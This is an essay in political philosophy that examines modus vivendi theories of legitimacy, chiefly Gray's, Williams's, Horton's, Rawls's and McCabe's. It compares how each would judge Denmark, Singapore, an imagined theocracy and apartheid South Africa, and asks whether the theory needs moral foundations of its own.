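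Wendt (2016) argues in *The Moral Standing of Modus Vivendi Arrangements* that some of these arrangements have better moral standing than others. This seems more sensible than dismissing them all, as Rawls tends to do, or praising them all. Many constitutions began on terms that suited the winners of a war, and it would be odd to reject them permanently for that reason.

How the parties treat each other once the terms are in force may be a more useful test of a modus vivendi. Horton says a modus vivendi limits how people may try to change it, so a stronger group that keeps making new threats is no longer observing one. The Huguenots received their terms of 1629 after a military defeat, but for some years they could still worship and petition the king. In 1681 royal officials began to quarter soldiers in Huguenot homes to force conversions, and by then the Huguenots no longer had a modus vivendi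 with the crown.

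## Which regimes count as legitimate

A government can keep the peace for decades without having a right to rule, so defenders of modus vivendi need a test of legitimacy besides peace. Willems (2012), in *John Grays Theorie des „modus vivendi“*, says they must find minimum moral standards for telling legitimate orders from illegitimate ones, unless they accept relativism.

Cvijanović (2006), in *Modus Vivendi*, uses the Aztecs to illustrate the problem. They sacrificed people because they believed an angry god might otherwise leave the world in darkness. They also had laws and courts, so a standard that required only order and the rule of law might count their regime as legitimate. Cvijanović thinks Gray has to reject this result because Gray takes his political theory from Hobbes, who wanted the state to protect people from violent death.

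### Gray's minimum conditions

Bacon reports that Gray requires a legitimate regime to prevent several evils, including genocide, institutionalised torture, religious persecution, the suppression of minorities, the humiliation of citizens, the destruction of the environment and a general failure to meet basic needs. In *Two Faces of Liberalism*, Gray adds that a legitimate regime today must keep the peace under a rule of law, have effective representative bodies, and let citizens remove the government without violence. It must also protect minorities from disadvantage and reflect the ways of life of its people.

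Few states fully meet all these conditions, and Gray allows for this by making legitimacy a matter of degree. In a passage quoted in Cockram's *A counter-enlightenment of the present* (2021), Gray says that a regime is illegitimate to the extent that its survival depends on systematic injury to a wide range of basic human interests. Police who occasionally beat suspects do a serious wrong, but their regime would survive if they stopped. A dictator who would lose power if he closed his torture chambers has a much weaker claim to rule.

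Taken literally, this wording is too lenient. A popular government might persecute a small sect because the majority dislikes its members. The government's survival would not depend on this injury, so Gray needs his list of evils to condemn it.

Both liberal and non-liberal regimes can meet Gray's conditions, because the conditions do not require a neutral state, a free market or the full set of liberal freedoms. A government may favour one religion or restrict missionaries and still protect everyone's basic interests. Gray calls his conditions minimal standards of decency and says, in another passage Cockram quotes, that they "are not liberal values writ large". He also denies that there can be a final list of human rights, since the evils they guard against change over time. This helps explain how he can praise the Ottoman Empire as a regime of toleration, although it gave people no recognised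 right to leave the religious community of their birth. He could say it did well for its time without saying it would be legitimate now.

The requirement that a government be removable is harder to reconcile with Gray's other statements. Gray (2000), in *Two Liberalisms of Fear*, describes democracy as "only one among a range of legitimate regimes in the late modern world". But people ruled by hereditary monarchs or clerics usually can't vote them out. Perhaps Gray uses "democracy" to mean only the full American or European model, and would accept a country where one party nearly always wins. Even so, the requirement excludes many of today's non-liberal regimes.

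### Williams's demand for a justification

Bernard Williams thought the first task of politics is to secure order, safety and the conditions of cooperation. But rulers who provide order also coerce people, and they usually claim it would be wrong to resist. Because they make this claim, which a mugger does not, they owe their subjects a justification. Williams (2005) calls this requirement the basic legitimation demand in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*.

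A regime can fail to meet the demand by terrorising some of its subjects. Williams thinks that one group terrorising another is the kind of situation politics is supposed to end, even if there is no open disorder. A regime can also fail because people accept its justification only as a result of its power. Suppose a king has every child taught that God chose his family to rule, and imprisons anyone who denies it. His subjects may sincerely believe he has a right to the throne, but Williams would not count their belief in his favour.

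This principle is difficult to apply, because all governments influence what children learn. British schools teach respect for Parliament, and Parliament pays for the schools. But British children can also read books by republicans and anarchists, and many who do still think Parliament has authority. A belief seems to count for more if people keep it after hearing serious criticism, though it is unclear from Williams's principle how much criticism they need to hear.

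Gray's standard mainly concerns how a regime treats people, whereas Williams also asks whether its rulers can justify their power to the people they rule. The answer can change over time. Many medieval peasants probably thought the divine right of kings was a sensible reason to obey, but few people in modern Europe would. Horton reads Williams as at least hinting that only liberal regimes can be legitimate in modern conditions, but he is sceptical of that idea.

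### Horton's test of acceptance

Horton ties legitimacy more closely to what the people under a regime think. He says a legitimate regime has a claim on its subjects' allegiance, so those who oppose its laws should try to change them without revolution or rebellion. People who commit ordinary crimes or civil disobedience do not usually deny this claim. A burglar may think burglary should be illegal, and a protester who blocks a road may respect the court that fines her.

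In this account, a regime can be legitimate without being popular. Horton dislikes the British government but accepts its authority because it won an election under the proper rules. He thinks Islamic ideas may appropriately help to determine who has authority in a mainly Muslim society, even though some citizens are not Muslims. People can also be mistaken about whether their own regime is legitimate. If voters accept a president because they think he won an election, but he secretly rigged it, he is not legitimate by their own criteria.

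Horton denies that consent creates legitimacy. He quotes Hume's remark that the English consented to their king because they thought him their lawful sovereign by birth. They recognised his authority first, and their consent expressed that recognition.

Horton judges whether people accept a regime by their attitudes and their conduct. He asks whether they see themselves as members of the political community and acknowledge, perhaps reluctantly, that its institutions can make binding decisions. He also asks whether they take part in politics, use the courts and claim the benefits of membership. A Scottish nationalist who votes in British elections and sues her landlord in a British court seems to be party to the British settlement, even if she says she has never accepted it. Horton thinks a mental reservation alone does not put her outside it.

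Horton concedes that there is no modus vivendi with a man who refuses to recognise the courts and joins an armed rebellion, and that the arrangement has no valid claim on him as a party to it. When many people are in this position, the regime's legitimacy becomes doubtful, and it may disappear if their rejection is deep and widespread. Horton does not say how many dissenters this would take.

Other people accept some institutions and reject others. Members of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin stand for the British parliament but refuse to take their seats, although they serve as ministers in the devolved government in Belfast. Their conduct suggests that they accept the settlement in Northern Ireland but not the authority of the parliament in London. Horton's test is useful here because it allows for partial acceptance, so we don't have to call them simply loyal or disloyal.

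### Rawls on decent peoples

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argues that liberal societies should treat some non-liberal societies as equals. He calls these societies decent. A decent society has no aggressive aims and respects basic human rights, including the rights to life, personal property and freedom from slavery. Its law treats similar cases alike and gives people some freedom of conscience, though not necessarily equal freedom. Its judges and officials must sincerely believe that the law serves a common idea of justice, and its rulers must consult the different groups in society and answer their objections.

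Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but members of other religions can worship without fear and serve in the army. Rawls thinks such a country is less just than a liberal one, but he claims that liberal peoples should not use sanctions or force to make it change.

Rawls distinguishes decent peoples from benevolent absolutisms, whose rulers respect human rights but give their subjects no meaningful part in political decisions. A benevolent sultan who consulted none of his subjects would therefore fail Rawls's test. He would also fail Gray's, because his subjects could not remove him, but he might pass Horton's if they regarded him as their rightful ruler.

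### Four regimes compared

We can apply the standards to a liberal democracy such as Denmark, to Singapore, to an imaginary theocracy and to South Africa under apartheid. In the theocracy, senior clerics choose the ruler, and only members of the official religion can hold high office. Other religions may worship openly, a council hears their complaints, and anyone may emigrate with their property. Rawls's column shows whether he would count each people as liberal or decent, which is not quite the same as whether its regime is legitimate.

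| Regime | Gray | Williams | Horton | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes as liberal |
| Singapore | Probably passes | Uncertain | Probably passes | Probably passes as decent |
| Theocracy with free emigration | Fails | Uncertain | Passes if its people accept it | Passes as decent |
| Apartheid South Africa | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Denmark passes all four tests, but Horton's judgement of its legitimacy depends on what Danes think and do. If most people in one region stopped recognising the Danish courts, he would have reason to doubt the state's legitimacy there, even if the courts were as fair as before.

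The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, and in 2025 it won 87 of the 97 elected seats with about two thirds of the vote. Singaporeans could vote it out, so the regime seems to meet Gray's condition that a government be removable, although ministers have sued opposition politicians for defamation and bankrupted some of them. Singaporeans use the courts and take part in public life, which is evidence of acceptance in Horton's sense. Their high turnout is weaker evidence, because voting is compulsory.

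Singapore's treatment of Jehovah's Witnesses is the main reason to doubt that it meets Gray's and Rawls's standards. The government bans their organisation and imprisons young men who refuse military service on religious grounds. Gray's list of evils includes religious persecution, and Rawls says that a decent people persecutes no religion. But Gray also asks whether a regime depends on wide and systematic injury, and Singapore's does not depend on imprisoning a few conscientious objectors. Rawls makes no similar allowance, so a strict reader of *The Law of Peoples* might say that Singapore narrowly fails his standard.

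Williams's verdict on Singapore is uncertain for a different reason. The government does not keep order by terrorising its subjects, and it can justify its power by pointing to safety and prosperity. It also has considerable influence over the local press, so some Singaporeans may accept this justification because they seldom hear it challenged. But they can travel and read foreign newspapers, so state power alone probably does not explain their support. If Williams thinks only liberal regimes can be legitimate in modern conditions, he would have to judge Singapore illegitimate regardless of why its citizens support it.

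Rawls and Gray disagree most clearly about the theocracy. Rawls would count it as decent because it closely resembles Kazanistan. Gray would reject it because the people cannot remove the clerics, though it might pass if he relied only on his list of evils, since the clerics do not persecute or torture anybody. Gray's test is therefore stricter than Rawls's on this point, which is surprising because Gray usually presents himself as the more permissive.

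On Horton's view, the regime may be legitimate if believers regard the clerics as rightful rulers and most unbelievers put up with them and use the council and the courts. Williams would ask how the clerics can justify their rule to an unbeliever. "God appointed us" will not persuade her, but she might accept the justification that they keep the peace and treat her fairly. He would also discount the believers' support if the clerics controlled every school and punished criticism of the faith.

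Rawls holds that a decent society that denies some religious groups full equality must grant a right to emigrate, but this right does not make up for persecution. If ruling clerics closed every temple except their own, he would no longer count the society as decent, even if they paid for the worshippers to leave. Under Horton's test, people who leave show that they reject the regime, but staying does not amount to accepting it. In the essay that Horton quotes, Hume says that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language cannot freely choose to leave his country.

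Apartheid fails all four standards, for different reasons. The white minority could not have kept its power without pass laws, forced removals and the denial of political rights to the black majority, so the regime's survival depended on the kind of injury Gray describes. Williams would say that the state gave white people order by terrorising black people. The regime failed Rawls's test because it denied most of its people equal treatment under the law and any real consultation. Horton would point out that the black majority did not accept the regime's authority, and that the support of white voters could not make up for this.

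### Would a decent modus vivendi be liberal?

The political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta thinks value pluralism does little to make liberalism less attractive. In *Pluralism After Liberalism* (1997), he argues that Gray underestimates how closely any reasonably decent modus vivendi would resemble liberalism in the modern world. Gray had recently denied that liberal institutions had any special privileges. Three years later, his conditions for legitimacy included representative bodies and a government that citizens can remove, so he had moved some way towards Mehta's position.

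One reason to agree with Mehta is that people in modern states move around, read the news and compare their treatment with other people's. If a government lets only one group use the courts, the other groups will soon hear about it. A ruler who wants lasting peace among such people will probably have to give them fair courts, some religious freedom and a safe way to complain. Singapore has all of these to some degree, and in this respect it looks more like Denmark than the Ottoman Empire.

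Rossi thinks Gray's justification gives liberalism too little support. He describes Gray's standard as a threshold, so all regimes that secure peaceful coexistence and protect basic rights are on a par, whether or not they are liberal. Even if liberal government is the best modus vivendi for a country today, someone may devise a better arrangement later. Liberals who accept this justification must therefore give up both their universal ambitions and their belief that liberalism is superior to other ideologies. Rossi expects many of them to find this too much to give up.

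Rossi goes too far in adding that Gray could not object if people replaced a liberal regime with another that met the standard. If Denmark's government has a right to rule, a movement that wants to replace parliament with a council of elders must persuade the Danes by lawful means. It may not seize power just because the council would also be legitimate.

But the same reasoning protects legitimate non-liberal regimes. If Singapore's is one of them, Singaporean liberals may campaign and stand for election, but they may not stage a coup. Gray's standard therefore protects liberal regimes against overthrow without ranking them above other legitimate regimes, and Rossi's main conclusion still holds.

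Mehta and Rossi can both be right, because Mehta describes what decent settlements look like and Rossi describes what Gray's justification can establish. If every legitimate regime came to have independent courts and wide religious freedom, liberals would have fewer serious rivals, but a regime that met Gray's conditions without being fully liberal would still have as much right to rule as a liberal one.

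If Mehta had made the stronger claim that only liberal regimes can meet the conditions, they could not both be right, and liberalism would regain its privileged standing in the modern world. It is hard to say how close Gray's conditions come to excluding every non-liberal regime. Rawls had to invent Kazanistan as his example of a decent non-liberal society, and Singapore is a borderline case in several ways. But Mehta's weaker claim seems enough to explain why Gray's permissive theory would approve of fewer non-liberal regimes than he often suggests.

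### A standard for judging regimes everywhere

In *Modus Vivendi as a Global Political Morality*, the political philosopher David McCabe (2018) considers whether theorists of modus vivendi can offer a political morality for the whole world, meaning a framework for evaluating institutions in any country. This is a separate question from how governments should deal with each other. At Helsinki in 1975, for example, Western governments and the Soviet bloc were able to agree to respect existing borders and make promises about human rights without deciding that each other's regimes were legitimate.

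McCabe says a global standard has to meet two challenges. It must differ in a basic way from the liberal moralism that its supporters reject, so it should not depend on parochial ideas about universal norms, human nature or human interests. It must also be a convincing guide to political morality, which requires some universal standards of minimally decent treatment. These demands are in tension. If the standard requires only that groups find terms they can live with, two armed groups could satisfy it by agreeing to divide a third group's land. If it forbids this because everyone has an interest in keeping a home, it begins to resemble the theories it was supposed to replace.

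McCabe asks whether modus vivendi is a real alternative to liberal moralism or only a more modest and sensible version of it. Gray's conditions seem closer to the second, because they rest on claims about what all human beings need. In practice, they still differ from most liberal theories because they don't require a country that meets the minimum to become more liberal.

A global standard of legitimacy also does not settle how other states should respond to a regime that fails it. In The New York Review of Books, Ryan reports that Gray thinks the case for intervention becomes hard to resist when a state treats its citizens cruelly enough. But an invasion can kill more people than the regime would have harmed. If the theocracy fails the standard only because its citizens cannot vote out the clerics, its neighbours have no good reason to invade.

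### Knowing whether people accept a regime

Horton's test is hardest to apply where people can go to prison for saying they reject the government. In May 1989 the East German authorities reported that almost 99 percent of voters had supported the official list of candidates. The following March, in the country's first free parliamentary election, the successor to the ruling party won about 16 percent. The authorities had falsified the first result, but people had also felt pressure to vote and to be seen approving the list. An observer who judged acceptance by public conduct in 1989 would have badly overestimated it.

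Horton partly answers this by excluding serious direct threats, so people who obey only from fear of the police are not party to a modus vivendi. But this exclusion doesn't give us a way to recognise who is obeying only from fear. Most people in a dictatorship have several reasons for paying their taxes, and fear may be only one of them.

Researchers can sometimes reduce the effect of fear on survey answers with a list experiment. They randomly divide people into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list she agrees with, but not which ones. The first group's list has four harmless statements, and the second group's list adds a fifth, "The government has a right to rule". If people agree with 2.0 statements on average in the first group and 2.6 in the second, the difference suggests that about 60 percent accept the government's right to rule. If 90 percent say they accept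 it when asked directly, many of them are probably hiding their opinion.

This method does not work for someone who thinks the police will punish her for answering at all. It also does not answer Williams's objection, since people who have heard only official propaganda may honestly agree with the statement. No one can learn whether their acceptance would survive criticism unless the government lets them hear some. A ruler who imprisons his critics therefore prevents everyone, including himself, from finding out how much of his support is genuine.

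People's conduct is better evidence of whether they accept a regime when refusing is fairly safe. Under apartheid, millions of black South Africans carried the passes the law required, but this is weak evidence that they accepted the regime, because the police arrested people without them. In 1984 the government offered Coloured and Indian South Africans their own chambers of parliament, while still excluding the black majority. Opponents called for a boycott, which people could join by staying at home. Only about three in ten registered Coloured voters and two in ten registered Indian voters voted.

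## Whether the theory has moral foundations of its own

Gray can call apartheid illegitimate because it harmed interests that he thinks all human beings have. But a minister in the apartheid government could have asked why he should care about other people's interests. A theory of modus vivendi needs an answer, and the two obvious answers both raise problems.

Suppose a mediator urges two clans to end a feud, and one of the chiefs asks why he should. The mediator could answer that everyone ought to live in peace with their neighbours, whatever else they want. But this is a universal moral principle, and Gray objects when liberals claim universal authority for their own principles. The mediator could instead answer that the chief is losing cattle and sons to the feud. This answer relies on no universal principle, but it gives the chief no reason to stop if he would rather lose his sons than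 share the valley.

Hausheer imagines belonging to a warrior class that would rather dominate others, or die fighting, than coexist peacefully. He asks how a radical pluralist could object. Courage and glory are goods, and a society of cautious farmers has less of them. If Gray replies that peace matters more than glory, he has ranked two goods for everybody. Hausheer concludes that however minimal Gray makes the basis for common institutions, it will still contain some value judgement, which people can criticise in the way Gray criticises Rawls.

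This objection is not very damaging if it means only that Gray cannot persuade the warriors. Rawls would do no better, and the farmers can arm themselves without first convincing the warriors that they are wrong. But Gray also calls some regimes illegitimate, which implies that the warriors would have no right to terrorise the farmers even if they won. He needs a standard for this that applies to the warriors whether or not they accept it.

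Bacon makes the charge more general. He argues that Gray attacks Enlightenment liberals for trying to transform people's traditional beliefs by reason and for prescribing universal limits to political authority, but then does both himself.

### Interests that nearly all ways of life share

Gray denies that peace is a transcendent value that every way of life must honour. He defends modus vivendi, in a passage Bacon quotes, on the ground that "all or nearly all ways of life" have something to gain from living at peace with others. Monks and merchants want different things, but both need food, safety and some confidence about the future. Gray explains universal evils in a similar way, since he thinks the experience of torture, for instance, is much the same for everyone, whatever their ethical beliefs.

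Rossi defends Gray against the suspicion that his appeal to shared interests is covertly moral. He says people simply happen to share these interests, and even these can conflict, so no system of rights protects them all equally. He also contrasts modus vivendi with utilitarianism. In any possible world, a utilitarian can in principle look for the choice that produces the most utility, but a modus vivendi may not be available, because it depends on the parties having enough in common to want one.

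Bacon thinks that an interest shared by nearly all ways of life is, for practical purposes, the same as the transcendent value Gray rejects. That seems hasty, because a universal claim need not be a moral one. A doctor who says that all human bodies need vitamin C is not making a moral claim. It is harder to get from shared interests to duties. If everyone has an interest in avoiding torture, each person has a reason to avoid being tortured, but it does not follow that anyone has a reason to protect others from it. Two clans that both need water may fight over the only well because they share that need. Rossi says that people's basic interests generate duties, but they do so only if other people's interests count. This is a modest moral premise, and no fact about what people need can establish it.

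The words "nearly all" also allow for exceptions such as the warrior. Rossi accepts that some groups may see their basic interests as incompatible with other people's. He expects this to be rare, but a single such group can start a war.

Other critics doubt that Gray's minimum has any definite content. Bacon says that people find different things humiliating. He also borrows an argument from the American literary theorist Stanley Fish that a standard such as "Don't be cruel" is either too general to settle any disputes or given a specific meaning that others will reject. The political theorist Matt Sleat, in a passage Cockram quotes, adds that people decide through politics which human rights to revise and which to phase out, so a list of rights cannot be a neutral condition independent of politics.

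These arguments show that Gray's minimum is unclear at the edges, but not that it is empty. People disagree about whether a strip search or a school dress code is humiliating, but there is much less room for disagreement about selling someone's children. American slaveholders used the threat of sale to control the people they owned, so they understood how terrible a sale was. This supports Gray's claim that such experiences are much the same for everyone. But the claim is not enough, since the slaveholders knew about the suffering and went on causing it.

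Cockram suggests that Gray should give up the universal minimum and adopt something like Horton's test of acceptance. He supposes that people will not accept intolerable coercion, so the regimes they accept will protect most of what makes life tolerable. But people have often accepted regimes that intolerably coerced others, as most white citizens of Alabama accepted slavery in 1850. Cockram could answer that the slaves were subject to the regime too, so it also needed their acceptance. That is surely right, but it relies on the same moral premise, that everyone counts.

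### Does pluralism support toleration?

In his 2006 reply to his critics, Gray wrote that modus vivendi "cannot be decoupled from value pluralism". Jones (2006), in *Toleration, Value-pluralism, and the Fact of Pluralism*, examines whether Gray's value pluralism can produce the mutual toleration that a modus vivendi needs. He distinguishes value pluralism from the fact of pluralism, which is that people are committed to conflicting beliefs, values and ways of life. People could still have these conflicting commitments even if only one of the ways of life were any good.

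Even if everyone accepted value pluralism, their ways of life could still conflict. Herders and farmers in a valley might each think that the others live well. But the same land cannot be both open pasture and fenced fields, and the herders may care more about keeping their own way of life than about making room for another good one. Gray's theory predicts such conflicts, because he says that some goods need social structures that cannot exist together. The herders could drive the farmers out, perhaps cruelly, without misunderstanding pluralism.

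Rossi reaches the same conclusion more abstractly. He says that we cannot infer that people should tolerate diversity from the fact that it exists.

Gray thinks that when people fully accept pluralism, the rivalries between universal religions disappear. That might end some attempts to convert people by force, but it would not help the herders and farmers, who are fighting over land. If people tolerate only what they dislike or think wrong, it is also odd to call the result toleration, because two religious groups that admire each other's faith have little to tolerate.

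Pluralists disagree about what follows from their theory. Weinstock, in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, reports that William Galston thinks pluralism supports a liberalism based on toleration instead of autonomy, while Gray thinks it requires us to reject liberalism outright. Their disagreement suggests that at least one of them is relying on something besides pluralism.

A further difficulty is that the people who most need a settlement usually reject pluralism. Gray says that conflicts between fundamentalists with universal claims are "founded on errors", and elsewhere calls such beliefs illusions. A missionary who accepted this would have to conclude that the souls she had tried to save were never in danger. Horton objected that believers who accepted it would probably think their way of life had less value than they had supposed. Gray replied that many worthwhile lives have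 been based on illusions. Bacon answers that people do not usually find value in something they know is an illusion. He considers secular Jews and Muslims who keep religious customs a possible exception, but doubts that many of them would call those customs illusions.

Gray says that modus vivendi does not "aim to convert the world to value pluralism". Bacon finds it bizarre to want people to accept modus vivendi without also accepting the truth that motivates it. But a patient can take a medicine without believing the doctor's theory of how it works. Gray could offer a missionary a settlement that she accepts for her own reasons, and keep pluralism as his explanation of why philosophers should not look for anything better.

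This reply makes Gray's position consistent, but it also makes pluralism much less important to his case. The missionary's toleration no longer depends on pluralism, and a philosopher who rejects pluralism will need some other reason to favour modus vivendi. Horton (2006), in *John Gray and the Political Theory of Modus Vivendi*, argues that pluralism is too controversial and has too many difficulties to support the theory securely. In his later essay on toleration, Horton says that Gray is in much the same position as liberals who insist on the truth of their principles of justice, since both depend on a highly contested philosophical theory.

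### Peace as a condition of other aims

A defender of modus vivendi could drop value pluralism and appeal to prudence instead. War destroys harvests, closes schools and kills people, so anyone with plans for the future has a reason to prefer peace, whatever they think about the nature of value. A missionary can accept this argument without doubting her religion. Bacon sees reason to believe that this kind of theory, which is closer to Hobbes's, would suit Gray's needs.

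Hausheer's warrior will not accept the argument, because fighting is one of the things he wants to do. Fearon's model of bargaining shows what difference he makes. Two groups are again dividing public offices worth 1, and group A would win them all with probability p, but now a fight may cost the two groups different amounts, *a* for A and *b* for B. A accepts any share of at least p − *a*. B accepts any share for A of up to p + *b*. A share that suits both exists whenever

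*a* + *b* ≥ 0.

When war itself would harm both groups, as it usually would, some peaceful division is always possible. But suppose that A's members enjoy fighting so much that war itself is worth 0.3 to them, so *a* is −0.3. The groups are equally strong, and the harm of war to B is 0.2. A then demands at least 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of the offices, while B will concede at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and they fight. If the harm to B is 0.4 instead, B will concede up to 0.9, so they can settle on any share for A between 0.8 and 0.9. A group that dreads war enough can therefore make peace with one that enjoys it, but only by giving up a large share of the offices.

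Few groups are like this, but the prudential argument has a more common weakness, which Rawls saw in any modus vivendi. A majority that could easily crush a small sect has little prudential reason to offer it anything. According to a review of *Toleration* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon finds toleration as modus vivendi too thin and unstable, partly because nothing guarantees its principles.

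Majorities often treat small groups better than prudence requires. Bacon mentions the British law that lets Sikhs ride motorcycles without crash helmets. Even Brian Barry, a stern critic of multiculturalism, allowed that there could be a pragmatic case for such exemptions. But Parliament is very unlikely to have feared a Sikh uprising over helmets. More likely, it passed the law because the turban matters a great deal to Sikhs and the exemption burdens other people little. That is a good reason only for legislators who already care about what matters to Sikhs.

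### What counts as peace

People who put peace first have to decide what to count as peace. Fossen describes the central idea of recent modus vivendi theories as the priority of peace over justice, meaning that it is more important for people to live together without violence than to do so on morally correct terms. Hobbes held a pure version of this view, since he let the sovereign decide what was just. Recent defenders of modus vivendi do not want to endorse every tyranny that keeps the peace, so they accept only a peace that meets some further condition. Fossen argues that they cannot justify these conditions without the kind of moral argument that realists hoped to avoid.

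Gray requires common institutions to make room for many forms of life. Wendt proposed a different condition in a 2013 article that Fossen discusses. In what Wendt calls "ambitious peace", every freely associated group can live according to its conscience without outside interference. Wendt denies that this is a conception of justice, because each group follows its own conception. Fossen replies that ambitious peace still depends on a particular idea of freedom and on a distinction between a group's internal and external affairs, and that both need defending.

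Suppose a sect arranges marriages for its daughters at sixteen. Under Wendt's ideal, outsiders must leave the sect alone if its members have freely associated and the marriages are an internal matter. But the daughters were born into the sect, and whether they belong to it freely depends on what we think about parents, children and consent. We cannot apply the ideal to them without answering questions about justice.

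Fossen also objects that these theories begin with a conflict between groups and treat government as the solution, when governments can also cause the violence. In early 2011, while crowds in Cairo were demanding his removal, President Hosni Mubarak told Egyptians that they had to choose between chaos and stability. Fossen points out that much of the violence came from the regime's campaign of intimidation, in which its supporters rode into Tahrir Square on camels and beat protesters. If we say that Egypt was at peace until the protesters disturbed it, we have already accepted Mubarak's description of events.

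Fossen suggests that we think about modus vivendi from the point of view of someone in a political conflict. That person first asks "what can I live with?", which means more than what she can physically survive. A Catholic who could stay safe only by denouncing her priest might decide that she could not live with that. This realistically describes how people decide whether to keep working within a regime they dislike. But a slaveholder may sincerely feel that he cannot live with abolition, and we need some other reason to give his answer less weight than the slave's.

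In his later article, *The Moral Standing of Modus Vivendi Arrangements*, Wendt deals with the problem more openly by asking what gives some of these arrangements better moral standing than others. Two ceasefires might save the same number of lives, but in only one does the winning side let refugees return home. We can think this one is better and still be glad of both, but we are then judging them by a moral standard that does not come from the parties' agreement. Degrees of moral standing make imperfect settlements easier to defend, but the defence still depends on morality.

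### McCabe's liberal version

In *Modus Vivendi Liberalism*, McCabe (2010) offers modus vivendi as an alternative defence of the liberal state, but he still accepts liberal commitments. He begins with what he calls the justificatory requirement, the liberal idea that a state must be able to justify its basic institutions to its citizens. Gentile (2018) explains in *Modus vivendi liberalism, practice-dependence and political legitimacy* that Rawls offers this justification only to citizens who are reasonable in his sense, whereas McCabe wants to include people who are illiberal or sceptical about liberal values.

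Praising autonomy will not win a farmer over to liberalism if he doesn't value it and would like to live in a Calvinist state. But he may realise that he has no chance of getting one, that a Catholic or an atheist state would be worse, and that a liberal state at least lets him worship as he likes and raise his children in his faith. The liberal state is then his second choice. If his Catholic and atheist neighbours reason in the same way, they can all have good reasons to accept liberal institutions that none of them admires.

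Rossi and Horton both describe McCabe as basing modus vivendi on value pluralism, and Rossi adds that he relies on a robust idea of personal autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with a summary of one of McCabe's chapters. There he says that pluralism makes liberal arguments less persuasive, but that liberals cannot use it to their own advantage because many of the citizens they need to persuade reject it. If the summary is accurate, McCabe's theory has an advantage over Gray's, because the farmer can accept McCabe's without believing that Catholics live well.

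The farmer's reasons depend on how likely he is to get the state he wants, though. If four fifths of the population were Calvinists, he might well get it, and accepting a liberal state would look like a pointless sacrifice. McCabe therefore also asks citizens to presume that the interests of all persons matter equally. This would give the farmer a reason to respect his Catholic neighbours even if he could easily outvote them. But if he believes that God has told Calvinists to govern, he will reject this presumption for the same reasons he rejects autonomy.

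Gentile considers two readings of McCabe's presumption. It may reflect an equality that already exists in a society's institutions, in which case it depends on contingent facts about that society. Or it may hold independently of any institutions, but then it seems inconsistent with the realism McCabe started from. She thinks Horton avoids this problem only by giving up the attempt to be distinctively liberal.

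A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *modus vivendi liberalism theory and practice*, objects that McCabe criticises liberalism's appeal to reason without drawing an adequate line against illiberal views. In *The limits of modus vivendi liberalism*, the tenth chapter of his book, McCabe concedes that his theory is "not entirely satisfying". It does not offer the solution to moral conflict that many people want from a political theory, one that reason vindicates and everyone wholeheartedly accepts. The concession is minor, because few people wholeheartedly accept their second choice, and the farmer who could get his first choice is a bigger problem for McCabe.

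### Horton's interpretive version

Horton gives up value pluralism and most of the ambition to prescribe. In *Modus vivendi and political legitimacy*, Horton (2019) describes legitimate institutions as the result of many settlements over time, which reflect conflicting values and interests as well as balances of power. For example, Church of England bishops sit in the House of Lords because of a long history of bargains and quarrels between crown, church and parliament, although a philosopher starting from scratch probably wouldn't propose this arrangement.

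On this approach, modus vivendi is mainly a way of understanding political institutions, and Horton doubts that political theory can give much guidance about which ones to adopt. The chief who prefers to fight therefore poses no problem for Horton, who can simply say that the two clans have no modus vivendi.

Gentile objects that Horton's account provides few resources for a normative defence of modus vivendi, and that a society governed by religious authorities could easily satisfy the account. Horton would accept the second point, since he does not think that only liberal regimes can be legitimate. The first is harder for him to dismiss. He says that a tyranny is not a modus vivendi, but saying so does not by itself criticise tyranny. If Horton is only classifying regimes, he has given people no reason to prefer a modus vivendi to a tyranny that keeps better order. If he thinks they should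 prefer it, he needs to explain why it matters that people accept the regime they live under.

Fossen finds a related ambiguity in Horton's work. Horton sometimes writes as though a modus vivendi exists whenever the parties accept its terms, which an observer could find out by studying their attitudes. Elsewhere he allows that people may disagree about whether they have one. Suppose a miner stops recognising the government after its police shoot strikers. If a modus vivendi depends only on acceptance, she has helped to end it. She would probably say the police had already ended it by shooting people. But she can be right only if some ways of treating people are unacceptable, and that is a moral judgement about governments as well as a fact about her attitudes.

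In his essay on toleration, Horton admits that any plausible way of dealing with deep disagreement must set some limits on what is permissible. He denies that this puts modus vivendi in the same position as Rawls's liberalism, because theories can differ about where the limits are and how people should draw them.

### Some norms or liberal norms?

Critics of Gray tend to conflate the claim that his theory needs some moral norms with the claim that it needs liberal ones. Hausheer's argument shows that anyone who wants to judge regimes, as Gray, Wendt and McCabe all do, needs some moral norms. They must at least hold that the basic interests of everyone under a regime count for something, even those of people too weak to cause trouble. Neither pluralism nor prudence can establish this. A purely descriptive theory could do without such a norm, but its defenders could not use the theory to condemn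 apartheid.

This norm is not specifically liberal. An Ottoman judge could have believed that the sultan must not rob or starve his Jewish subjects, without thinking them equal to Muslims or entitled to a vote. McCabe's presumption that all persons' interests matter equally is stronger, but it is not enough for liberalism either. A benevolent king might give everyone's interests equal weight without consulting anyone. To get from equal interests to a liberal state, we need further premises, such as that people are usually the best judges of their own interests.

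Bacon therefore moves too quickly from universal norms to liberal ones. Gray says that the aim of modus vivendi is to reconcile people with conflicting values through common institutions in which many forms of life can coexist. Bacon replies that this becomes an accurate summary of political liberalism if we replace "modus vivendi" with "liberalism". The summary does fit political liberalism, but it also fits an empire that lets each religious community keep its own marriage law. Gray denies that one kind of regime is best for every society, but he can consistently add that no society may torture its members, just as a town can ban unsafe houses without dictating their style.

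Bacon is more convincing when he says that Gray wants to transform people's beliefs. Rawls asks the missionary to accept principles of justice but leaves her free to think hers is the only true faith. When Gray ties modus vivendi to pluralism and calls her faith an illusion, he seems to expect a larger change of mind than Rawls does. He could avoid this by separating modus vivendi from pluralism, as Horton does. He could still keep his minimum conditions, because they depend on claims about human interests and not on the claim that many ways of life are good.

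Gray would still have to claim a smaller advantage over Rawls. The premise that everyone's basic interests count assumes less than Rawls's idea of free and equal citizens, and more people accept it, but Hausheer's warrior can reject both.

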